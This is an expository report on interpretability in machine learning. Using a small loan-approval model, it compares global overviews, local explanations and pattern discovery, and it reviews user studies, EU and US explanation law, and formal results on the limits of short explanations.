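# Global overviews, local explanations and pattern discovery in machine-learning interpretability

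## Three objectives and one example model

Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the branch of machine learning that studies how people can understand what a trained model does. Here, a model is a function that takes the values of some input variables, called features (such as income, debt, or the age of an account), and returns an output, which may be a class such as "approve" or "refuse" or a number such as a price. A learning algorithm finds this function by searching a large family of possible functions for one that fits a set of past cases. The result can be accurate even if people can't understand how it works. A bank can have a complete copy of its lending model, run it a million times, and still not know how to explain a refusal to a customer.

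People can read small models directly. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, attribute the complaint that models are "black boxes" to the large number of operations behind each prediction. They borrow the idea of a simulatable model from earlier work, meaning one whose predictions a person can reproduce by hand. Many models in use are too large for that. A single prediction from a neural network can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, sees no chance of a human following them.

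Random forests are a useful example because they are unreadable as a whole even though their parts are readable. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no tests on the features. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the data, with a random subset of the features available at each test. The forest's output is the majority answer of its trees, or their average if the output is a number.

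A small decision tree is easy to follow, but a random forest can contain hundreds of large ones. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) fitted forests with the software's default of 500 trees, and the single most representative tree had 330 splits in one simulation and 671 in another. Bénard and colleagues, who turn every node of every tree into an if-then rule, typically start with about 10,000 rules. The trees also differ from one another, which is the purpose of the randomness, according to *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2026). These differences improve accuracy, but they also spread the logic behind any one prediction across hundreds of dissimilar trees.

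So people mostly fall back on a post hoc explanation, which somebody computes after training, from outside or inside the finished model. (The alternative is to restrict the algorithm to models simple enough to read in the first place, which Molnar calls interpretability by design.)

### What people want explained

"Explain the model" can mean quite different things. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) distinguish three objectives in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, and the rest of this report uses their scheme.

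A global overview describes how a model generally behaves across its whole range of inputs. The standard form is a list of the most influential features. Haddouchi and Berrado require the overview to stay within human cognitive limits.

A local explanation explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Haddouchi and Berrado describe it as approximating the model in a small area around the case of interest, but any account of a single prediction counts. Working locally can make the job easier. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an older edition of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of apartment prices. Price may not rise in a straight line with size across the whole market, but if you vary the size of one 100-square-metre apartment by 10 square metres either way, a straight line might describe the change in price well.

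Pattern discovery means finding recurring groups, rules or typical cases in the data as the model treats them. In Haddouchi and Berrado's example, a telecom company predicts which customers will leave, and its marketing department wants to know the typical kinds of leaver so that it can design a campaign for each. The objective is hybrid when one method or display pursues two or three of these objectives together.

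Not all authors treat the three objectives as separate. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes only local and global interpretability. It defines local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and global interpretability as knowing "what patterns are present in general", which makes pattern discovery part of the global overview. Molnar likewise classifies prototypes (representative cases) under global methods, and the 2026 overview of tree ensembles uses only two categories of scope, global and local.

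This is defensible, since a pattern is not about any single prediction. The practical reason for a third heading is that an overview has to cover every input, at least on average, while a pattern can be very useful even if it covers only a tenth of the cases. Even a faithful ranking of features would not identify types of customer for the telecom marketers to write to.

### A loan model with three features

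The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank's model has three yes/no features: low debt (L), high income (H) and long-standing customer (C). All eight combinations are equally common among applicants. The model approves applicants who have low debt and at least one of the other two features, that is, L and (H or C).

| Low debt (L) | High income (H) | Long-standing customer (C) | Output |
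|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

The model approves a loan for three of the eight profiles. With inputs coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is f(L, H, C) = L × (H + C − H × C), where an output of 1 means approval.

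The products in that formula are interactions, cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A high income turns refusal into approval for a new customer with low debt but changes nothing for a customer with high debt. The question "how much does income matter?" therefore has no single true answer. It can be answered for each kind of applicant or as an average over all of them, in which case half of the high-income profiles get approval, against a quarter of the low-income ones.

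The applicant in the fourth row has low debt and a low income and is new to the bank. The model rejects the application. Here is one sentence for each objective.

- Global overview: low debt matters most, since the model approves three in four of the low-debt profiles and none of the others.
- Local explanation: the model refused this applicant for lack of both a high income and a long history with the bank, either of which would have been enough.
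- Pattern: four of the five refused profiles have high debt, whatever their income or history.

All three are true, but each is nearly useless for the other two jobs. If the bank sends the applicant the overview, the applicant learns that they already have the most important feature, and could reasonably conclude that the refusal was a mistake. A manager who treats the local explanation as a general policy ("we lend to people with a high income or a long history") will be wrong about three of the eight profiles, all with high debt. The pattern describes every refused profile except this applicant's, and it doesn't show which low-debt applicants get loans.

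The rule itself, L and (H or C), is shorter than any of the three sentences, and a reader can work all of them out from it. That works because the model has only three features. A forest of 500 deep trees usually has no rule this short, so somebody has to decide what to leave out.

One way to leave things out is to build a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the one that needs explaining. For the loan model the obvious candidate is "approve anyone with low debt". The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, meaning how often, or how closely, it agrees with the model. Where the outputs are classes, fidelity is a plain proportion:

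fidelity = (number of inputs x in the data with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs in the data)

where f is the model and g the surrogate. "Approve anyone with low debt" agrees with the loan model on seven profiles of eight, a fidelity of 87.5%, and no other single feature does as well. The one profile it gets wrong is our refused applicant.

Fidelity also depends on the mix of applicants. If low-debt, low-income newcomers made up half of all applicants, the same surrogate would match the model only half the time.

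A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose that at another bank nearly everyone with low debt owned a home, and nearly everyone else rented. A surrogate that used only home ownership would then score almost as well as one that used debt, even though the model never uses home ownership. Mairhöfer and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared 12 methods for interpreting random forests on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulations. In one simulation, where the outcome followed an exclusive-or rule (one condition or the other, but not both), the method that best reproduced the forest's predictions had low similarity to the forest in the variables it used. No method was best in every respect, and they recommend measuring similarity in both predictions and variables used, as well as the complexity of the explanation.

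### How existing methods divide

Haddouchi and Berrado searched for papers published from 2001 to 2021 that proposed a general method for interpreting random forests. They narrowed 974 results to 59 papers, which they sorted by objective and by technique. About 97% of the methods are post hoc. The rest are by-products of the forest algorithm, such as its built-in measure of variable importance.

Some techniques are used mainly for one objective. Feature-oriented methods, which work out how the features affect the predictions, make up about 30% of the total, and people use them mostly for overviews. Methods that rely on the similarity between cases are mostly for finding patterns, but they make up only 7% of the total, or about four papers, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Software templates and web interfaces make up about another 14% and are used for overviews or patterns.

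The largest group of methods, almost 40%, extracts a manageable set of if-then rules from the forest. Around 60% of these methods, or roughly a quarter of all those surveyed, serve all three objectives. Across all 59 papers, Haddouchi and Berrado put the overlap between objectives at about 55%.

More than half of the methods in this count serve at least two of the three objectives, which suggests that the objectives don't compete. The loan model shows how they can overlap. Two rules can be extracted from it: approve if debt is low and income is high, and approve if debt is low and the applicant is a long-standing customer. All other applicants are refused. Together the rules give an overview of the model, and each one describes a type of successful borrower. Comparing the refused applicant with each rule shows which condition is missing, which is a local explanation. Haddouchi and Berrado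 imagine doctors using a rule set for a disease in the same way, with each rule standing for a type of patient and each new patient explained by the type they belong to.

But the doctors would be reading the rule set differently each time, and they could do so only because it was complete and short. Haddouchi and Berrado list ways this fails on real forests. The rules may overlap and blur the overview, or the selection may favour accuracy and leave many cases with no rule to explain them. One method can serve several aims, but a single explanation as short as the three sentences about the loan model may well not. Any competition between the objectives arises when someone has to shorten the explanation.

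The 55% also calls for caution, because it is based on two reviewers' judgments, from reading the papers, of what the methods can be used for. Experiments with people are needed to show whether readers actually come away with an overview, a reason and a pattern, and Haddouchi and Berrado found such experiments in only eight of the 59 papers. Most were small. Four tested between 10 and 46 people with a background in machine learning, and three tested between 33 and 42 workers without one, hired through Amazon's online task marketplace. The largest recruited about a hundred such workers and 27 graduate students, but none of the models it showed them was a random forest.

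Studies with human participants are rare across explainable AI, not only in work on random forests. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm such a study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they checked only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which they cite, found that one in five had evaluated with users. The figure for random forests, eight in 59 or about one in seven, falls between the two estimates.

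## Which objective a task calls for

All three sentences about the loan model are true, so which one to give depends on what the reader will use it for. Someone deciding whether to approve the model needs an explanation that holds for every future applicant, while a refused applicant needs one that explains their own refusal. As a rough rule, an explanation should cover the same range of inputs as the decision it will inform.

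Applying the rule requires knowing who is asking, what they will do with the answer, and how much a mistake would harm them. The asker's position determines what they can check for themselves. A developer can run the model on a thousand test cases, while an applicant usually has only one letter. What the asker will do next determines the range of inputs the explanation must cover, and the harm from a mistake determines how much simplification they can accept. "Approve anyone with low debt" might be adequate as a briefing for a new branch manager, but not as an answer to our refused applicant.

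### From a vague request to a question

People tend to ask for "transparency" or "an explanation" without specifying the objective. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a question bank, in *Questioning the AI*, that can help clarify such requests. They started from the questions that existing explanation methods can answer, then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what their products' users wanted to know. Three of the nine question categories concern the training data, the output and the model's performance, one concerns how the whole model works, and five concern single cases.

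The table applies the questions about the model's behaviour to the refused loan applicant's case. Its wording is adapted from versions of the question bank in *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, and *TalkToModel* (2022), a system for questioning a model in ordinary language.

| Category | Question | Answer from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| How (whole model) | How does the model make predictions? | It approves people with low debt who also have a high income or a long history with the bank |
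| Why, why not | Why did this applicant get a refusal and not an approval? | Low income and a new account |
| What if | What would the model predict if this applicant had high debt? | Still a refusal |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that leads to approval? | A high income, or a long history |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the refusal? | Debt, as long as income stays low and the account stays new |

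The first row calls for a global overview and the others for local explanations. The question bank has no category for pattern discovery. Its closest match is a question like "What kind of instance gets this prediction?" For refusals, the answer is "people with high debt, plus low-income newcomers". Nobody can answer the performance questions from the model's formula, because measuring how often the model is wrong requires records of who repaid.

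In the interviews, why questions came up for every product, typically after a surprising output. Questions about the whole model came more often from people in quality control or with a technical background, and many of them only wanted to know the top features or whether the model used a certain feature. Informants mentioned only three what-if or how-to-change questions, although several thought such explanations would be useful. Of the 170 user questions that Liao and colleagues collected, 46 fell outside the question bank, including some about how the system would change over time or what a term meant. All of this evidence is second-hand, since designers at one company were reporting what their users ask.

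*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up project that collected questions directly from users. The team was building a model to predict which hospital patients were at risk of events such as unplanned admission. They gathered 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses, sorted them into categories, matched the important categories to methods, and then designed and tested the display. For each question, they also asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. These two additional questions are probably the most useful part of the procedure for anyone who has to repeat it, because the answers show what the person wants to do with the information.

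They can also expose a question that no explanation of the model will answer. One participant wanted to know what had worked for earlier patients with the same risk profile. Liao and colleagues classify this as a "how to be that" question. But the smallest change that lowers a model's risk score may not reduce the patient's actual risk, which is what the participant was asking about.

### Four cases

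An auditor who has to approve the loan model needs a global overview, and should also ask about errors. The questions listed in *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) include how often the system makes mistakes and what kind it is likely to make. The kind matters more here, because a mistake the auditor misses will recur for every applicant it affects until somebody notices. The overview can also be wrong, and the low-debt surrogate's errors all fall on one kind of applicant. So the auditor should find the cases the overview gets wrong and read local explanations for some of them.

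A person contesting a decision needs a local explanation, and the kind depends on their grounds. If a loan applicant suspects that the bank recorded their income wrongly, they need to know which inputs led to the refusal. If they want to reapply, they need the smallest change that would reverse it. If they suspect discrimination, a reason for their own refusal isn't enough. They need to know how the model treats comparable people, which is a question about groups. A wrong explanation can harm applicants because they can't check it. Someone wrongly told that debt was the problem might spend a year paying off a loan for nothing.

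Operators see outputs one at a time and have to act on each. One designer in the IBM interviews worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, the operator can do nothing, but if it is something small, a phone call might fix it. The operator needs the reason for this prediction quickly, in a form that distinguishes those two cases. Operators also need some idea of when to distrust the model, which a short overview, read once before they start, can supply. One hospital participant asked for a "cheatsheet" on the method, to know when to rely on clinical experience instead. One kind of error is also often worse than the other. A doctor reading scans will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a tumour, and will want to know that the model is tuned that way.

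Pattern discovery suits a scientist looking for new knowledge, who uses the model only to learn about something else. Another IBM informant said that their users, who analyse natural resources, already reason by analogy and would get more from similar examples than from a list of features. But the scientist may mistake a pattern in the model's behaviour for a fact about the world. "Four of the five refused profiles have high debt" describes the bank's rule and leaves open whether people with high debt fail to repay. Such a pattern is a hypothesis that the scientist still has to test on data that wasn't used to train the model.

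### What the law requires

In some cases, the law settles the choice of objective. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a European regulation think tank, sorted the EU's requirements by purpose, audience and context of use. Some concern the system as a whole, such as the duty on online platforms to disclose the "main parameters" behind their rankings. Others concern individual decisions, such as the platform work directive's requirement to give reasons for decisions about workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write that directive into national law.

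A refused borrower's main right in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which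 then weighs both sides' interests.

Sending our applicant the formula L × (H + C − H × C) might well fail this standard, even though the formula is complete. Telling them that either a high income or a long history would have led to approval is much closer to what the Court described. It is harder to say whether local methods can do the same for a complicated model.

US law requires less. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons in an adverse-action notice, or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a notice listed "income" and "length of relationship with the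 bank", our applicant would have the right reasons but wouldn't learn that fixing either one would be enough to get approved.

The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

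The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for whole systems and for individual decisions. It classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must document the system's general logic, its main design choices, and its accuracy for the groups of people on whom it will be used. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly. Under Article 86, a person contesting a decision with legal or similarly serious effects can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right. CERRE criticised the Commission's original draft for lacking such an article.

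In the 2024 text, both the high-risk rules and Article 86 apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter but covers only systems that the postponed chapter classes as high-risk. A lender working out its duties for December 2026 should therefore check the dates in the current consolidated text of Article 113 rather than rely on the 2024 version or the proposal. The GDPR right applies regardless, as do the documentation duties that began in August 2025 for new general-purpose models.

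### What people prefer and what they understand

Several studies have compared local and global explanations, more or less by asking people which kind they like. When the law leaves the choice open, it is easy to read too much into these results.

The largest set of ratings comes from *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), but language models produced the ratings it uses to compare local and global methods. GPT-5.4 scored explanations from 1 to 7 in the roles of developer, data scientist, manager and end user, and two other models served as a check. Local methods scored higher on task adequacy, meaning whether the explanation gave enough information to understand or judge the prediction (4.20 against 3.61). Global methods scored higher on faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation reflected the real reasoning of the model being explained (4.91 against 4.08). Overall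 interpretability did not differ significantly.

The task-adequacy question was about judging a prediction, so it favoured methods that explain individual predictions. The faithfulness score was the rater's impression, since the rater had the explanation and some background but could not test the model. Across two of the local methods, the score was almost unrelated to a direct test that removes the supposedly important features and measures how far the output moves. SHAP, a local method that divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, had the highest faithfulness score. The global methods' lead in faithfulness therefore depends on which local methods went into the average. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people to check the ratings but showed them only local explanations, so nobody has checked the gap between local and global methods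 with human raters.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 participants charts from four local and three global explanations, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.364 points on a five-point scale for local charts and 0.323 for global ones. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant (p = .80), though they point out that this doesn't establish that the gains are equal. The comparison measures the benefit of adding text, not whether local or global explanations are easier to understand. They also didn't test whether participants actually understood the model.

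*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations of heart-disease predictions, using responses from 49 people recruited online. The local explanation was the path that one patient took through a decision tree. The global one listed every rule leading to "high risk" and stated which rule applied to the patient. Average ratings for understandability hardly differed. Participants also ticked the features that mattered, which came closer to measuring understanding, and here they made more errors with the global explanation. Their error rate was 0.19 for the global version against 0.07 for the local one on small trees, and 0.30 against 0.13 on larger trees.

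Some of that gap comes from the scoring. After a local explanation, participants had to identify the features on the patient's path, while after a global one they had to identify every feature in the tree. In our loan example, that would mean ticking two boxes after the local explanation and three after the global one. The local and global versions also used different trees. When Sivaprasad and colleagues grouped the participants by their responses, 11 strongly preferred local explanations, 16 strongly preferred global ones, and 22 slightly preferred global ones. All three groups made more errors with the global version. Most participants were under 30, so few were the kind of patient such a model would be for.

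*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, found no reliable benefit from giving people both kinds of explanation. It tested a system that recommends research papers. The local explanation was two to four terms from the recommended paper, and the global one was a sidebar of the terms that counted most overall. In a first study of 30 computer scientists, those who had both felt better able to explain how the system should improve. But no result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and a second study with another 30 people didn't confirm the finding. The second study also tested whether participants could spot bad recommendations and found no significant differences in accuracy. On one of its two topics, people took longer when they had both explanations, but a follow-up didn't confirm an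 advantage for any version.

The clearest evidence that people's sense of understanding can differ from their actual understanding comes from a loan scenario. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them credit. One quarter got no explanation, and another saw the whole model as a points system, in which each feature earned points towards a threshold. The rest got a local explanation, either Shapley values (the feature shares that SHAP computes) or counterfactual explanations (here, the loan amount and the loan length at which the refusal would have become an approval). Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each topic.

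| Explanation | Felt able to change the result (1–7) | Correct answers on changing it (0–2) | Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | Correct answers on other cases (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to get the loan, but people who saw them did about as well on the test as people with no explanation. The test was hard to pass on common sense alone, because one of the right answers was to ask for a larger loan. Shapley values did help people identify whether a feature had counted for or against the application (1.52 correct answers, compared with 1.06 with no explanation). Counterfactuals helped people change the result but made them worse at predicting other cases.

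The points system did best on both tasks in the table, but it described a different, simpler model, with six features and a whole rule that fitted on the page, so the result doesn't show that global explanations are better in general. The experiment does show how a survey could mislead a bank. If the bank had only asked customers whether they now knew how to get the loan, it would have concluded that Shapley values worked.

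## What a short explanation must leave out

The whole rule for the points system in John-Mathews's experiment fitted on a page, an advantage few real models share. When a rule is too long to fit, anyone explaining the model has to leave something out. Several recent papers prove results about what is lost. Some measure the length of an explanation as the size of a computer program, and others count features.

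### Shorter than the model itself

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model f as a surrogate, g, that is simple enough for people to follow. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A model that approves everybody has a very low K. If a model's decisions follow no pattern, its K is about the length of a full table of its inputs and outputs.

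By Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation g must differ from the model f on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, which depends on the programming language. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than K(f), and by definition no program shorter than K(f) computes f.

An overview simpler than the simplest complete description of the model is wrong about some input. A local explanation can be much simpler, as in the earlier apartment example. If the predicted price never changes by more than 5,000 euros per square metre, then the prediction for this apartment is within 10,000 euros of the prediction for any otherwise identical apartment whose size differs by at most two square metres, no matter how complicated the model is elsewhere.

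Rao also proves that, for a given limit on complexity, the best local explanation never has a larger worst-case error in its region than the best global explanation has overall. This is because a global explanation can also serve as a local one, and its largest error in one region can't exceed its largest error overall.

Stitching local explanations together doesn't necessarily produce a short overview. One of Rao's constructions divides the input space into boxes and gives one output for each. With ten divisions per feature, that makes 1,000 boxes for three features and 100 billion billion for twenty. (This is only an upper limit, since a model with twenty features can still have a short description.)

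Patterns avoid the problem because they don't have to cover every input. For example, "The model refuses everyone with high debt" is correct for all four profiles it covers.

The theorem is too weak to support Rao's conclusion that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. It guarantees only that a short explanation disagrees with the model at least once, and an overview that is wrong about one applicant in ten million would probably satisfy most regulators. Rao also derives a lower bound on the error, but it applies to the worst-case error, which a single wrong answer maximizes in a yes/no model. How often a short explanation must be wrong depends on the model.

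Nobody can calculate K for a real model, either, because K is uncomputable, which means that no program can take an arbitrary function and return the length of its shortest description. Writing a short program for a model proves that its K is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that its K is high. Even a network with billions of parameters could in principle have a short description that nobody has found.

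K is also a poor measure of human effort, although Rao equates it with the minimum cognitive resources needed to understand a function. No reader could guess the next output of a pseudo-random number generator, even though its code can be only a few lines long. Anybody can use a long price list, despite its high K.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, are more careful on this point. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, not that every short explanation is interpretable, and this is enough to prove an impossibility. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could compute the model's output probabilities from it to any precision. Leaving out some smaller terms, their result for an input x and an output y is:

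−log(probability the model gives to y) + length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest program that turns x into y

For a model that performs well, the first term is small when y is the right output. So if the right outputs are complex, even a local explanation of how the model responds to a single input has to be long.

The inequality matters for systems that produce text or images, but hardly for a loan model, whose output is one word. A tiny program can print "approve" or "refuse", so the right-hand side is never more than a small constant. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, but they leave open what limits apply to such explanations, which are only partly faithful.

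### Counting features

Program length is too coarse a measure for our loan model, whose entire table of outputs takes eight bits. For models like this, it is more useful to limit the number of features in the explanation and ask how far those features settle the prediction. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure this by relevance, which has a local and a global form. For a set of features S:

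local relevance of S at x = probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random input that agrees with x on every feature in S

global relevance of S = the same probability when x is random as well

The global form is the average of the local form over all inputs. For example, the model approves three of the four low-debt profiles, so the local relevance of debt alone is 0.75 for each of those three and 0.25 for our refused applicant. It is 1 for each of the four high-debt profiles, all of which the model refuses. The global relevance of debt alone is therefore (3 × 0.75 + 0.25 + 4 × 1) / 8, or about 0.81.

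With no features, relevance is the chance that two random applicants get the same decision. The model approves both with probability 3/8 × 3/8 and refuses both with probability 5/8 × 5/8, which adds up to 0.53.

| Features in the explanation | Global relevance | Local relevance for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.625 |
| Debt | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| History with the bank | 0.56 | 0.75 |
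| Debt and income | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Debt and history | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Income and history | 0.625 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

The two columns rank the features in opposite orders. Debt is the best single feature for an overview and the worst for explaining our applicant's refusal. Knowing only that the applicant had low debt is worse than knowing nothing, because it would lead someone to expect an approval. Among the pairs, income and history explain the refusal completely but make the weakest overview. If a report has room for only two features, its author has to choose between describing the model well and explaining this refusal.

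Global relevance reaches 1 only with all three features, yet every decision has a sufficient reason with at most two. High debt is enough for a refusal. Low debt with either a high income or a long history is enough for an approval. Our applicant's low income and new account are enough for a refusal. The overview needs all three features because the sufficient pair varies between applicants.

The one-line rule "approve if debt is low" has a fidelity of 87.5%, but this good average hides the fact that its only error is our applicant. Fidelity and relevance are related. Suppose a rule groups applicants by their values on S and gives each group its more common decision. If the rule is wrong about a share e of a group, two random members of the group get different decisions with probability 2e(1 − e), which lies between e and 2e.

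But adding a feature can improve one measure without changing the other. If the rule can use income as well as debt, it still gets one profile in eight wrong, because the model approves exactly half of the applicants with low debt and a low income. Fidelity stays at 87.5%, but relevance rises from 0.81 to 0.875, because all the remaining uncertainty is now in that group. Someone who relied on fidelity alone would conclude that income wasn't worth mentioning.

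*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar divergence for explanations of single predictions, with fidelity and relevance ranking the methods differently in tests on 16 benchmarks. Fidelity averages the error over a whole neighbourhood of inputs. An explanation can therefore score well and still be wrong about the inputs that share the feature values it cites, which are the ones a reader will apply it to.

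### Why the complete overview can't be shortened

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) use a link between local and global explanations to prove that a cleverer choice of features couldn't make the complete overview of the loan model shorter. They define a contrastive reason for a prediction as a set of features whose values could be altered to change the prediction. For our applicant, income alone is a contrastive reason, and so is history alone. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction for every input, which means that the set's global relevance is 1.

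A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every prediction, a link called a duality. If it shared none with one of them, altering the features in that contrastive reason could change the prediction while all the features in the global reason stayed fixed, so the global reason wouldn't be sufficient.

A hitting set shares at least one member with each set in a collection. Bassan and colleagues give an example in which the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, where the numbers stand for features. No feature is in all three, so a hitting set needs at least two members. The pairs {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} are all hitting sets.

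For a real model, though, there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, where minimal means that no feature can be removed. To see why, suppose that altering a group of features changes some prediction, and alter them one at a time. At some step the output must change, and at that step a single feature made the difference for some input. That feature is a contrastive reason by itself, so every global sufficient reason has to include it. A feature that never makes the difference in this way is redundant and can be dropped. Only one set remains, made up of every feature that can change some prediction by itself. (The contrastive reasons in the six-feature example include no single features, so they can't be the full collection for any real model.)

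In the loan model, changing debt can change the decision for an applicant with a high income, and changing income or history can change it for our applicant. The complete overview must therefore include all three features. In general, if an overview omits a feature the model ever uses, changing that feature alone could reverse the decision for at least one possible input.

In a large model, nearly every feature may matter to somebody. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the complete set often includes almost all the features, which makes it uninformative as an overview. An auditor can still use it to try to prove that a model never uses a protected feature such as gender, because that feature would have to be outside the set.

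Accepting a relevance below 1 makes short overviews possible again, but they are no longer unique. If the bank's manager asks for a relevance of at least 0.85, debt and income are enough, and so are debt and history. Both pairs are minimal, meaning that removing either feature would lower the relevance below 0.85. Two analysts could therefore give the manager different lists and both be right. In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues prove that for some models with n features, the number of minimal sets grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n.

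### Short to read, slow to find

Finding a short explanation can take far more computation than finding a long one. Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set of features for one prediction and for a whole model. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems labelled NP-complete or coNP-complete have no fast general method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder still.

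| Type of model | Smallest set for one prediction | Smallest set for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Fast |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

A linear model adds up a weighted score and compares it with a threshold, like a points system. For one applicant, we know how much each feature contributes to the score, so we can easily check whether the features on a list determine the outcome. For the whole model, the check has to work for every possible applicant. A one-point feature can change the outcome only if some combination of the other features' points adds up to exactly one point below the threshold. With 50 yes/no features, the other 49 have more than 500 trillion combinations. When the weights can be large numbers, no known shortcut works in every case.

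For decision trees and neural networks, it is easier to find the set for the whole model because there is only one minimal set. You can start with all the features and go through them in any order, dropping each one if the rest still fix every prediction. Each check is fast for a decision tree. For a neural network each check is coNP-complete, but the procedure needs only one per feature, and Bassan and colleagues suggest running these checks with software built to verify neural networks.

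A single prediction can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. One proof uses a model that outputs yes when at least half of its features are yes. With 20 features, any ten of them form a minimal sufficient reason for an input where all 20 are yes, so that input has 184,756 such reasons. The model as a whole has exactly one minimal sufficient reason, which contains all 20 features. The local reasons are half as long, but there are generally far more candidates to search through.

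These are all worst-case results, and explanations of a particular model may be much easier to compute. The results also don't measure how readable an explanation is. A computer can quickly find the complete list of features for a global explanation of a decision tree, but that list may be too long to be useful to a person, so the table doesn't show that trees are easier for people to understand globally than locally.

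The difference persists when the explanation only has to reach some chosen relevance. Global relevance never falls when features are added, because splitting a group of applicants into smaller groups can't make the groups less uniform on average. Local relevance can fall, as it does for our applicant when adding debt lowers it from 0.625 to 0.25. Dropping features one at a time therefore finds a minimal set globally, because once no single feature can be dropped, no larger group can be either. Locally, relevance might fall below the target after one removal and recover after a second, so the procedure can stop too early. For decision trees with independent features, Bassan and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that finding a minimal set is fast globally and NP-hard locally. They prove the same gap for neural networks and tree ensembles when the inputs come from a fixed data set.

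A fixed data set covers only a small part of the possible inputs. Twenty yes/no features allow more than a million combinations, and interactions between features may not show up in the few that the data contain. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm covers all possible combinations. Given a limit of k features, it returns a set whose global relevance is, with high probability, within a chosen margin of the best possible.

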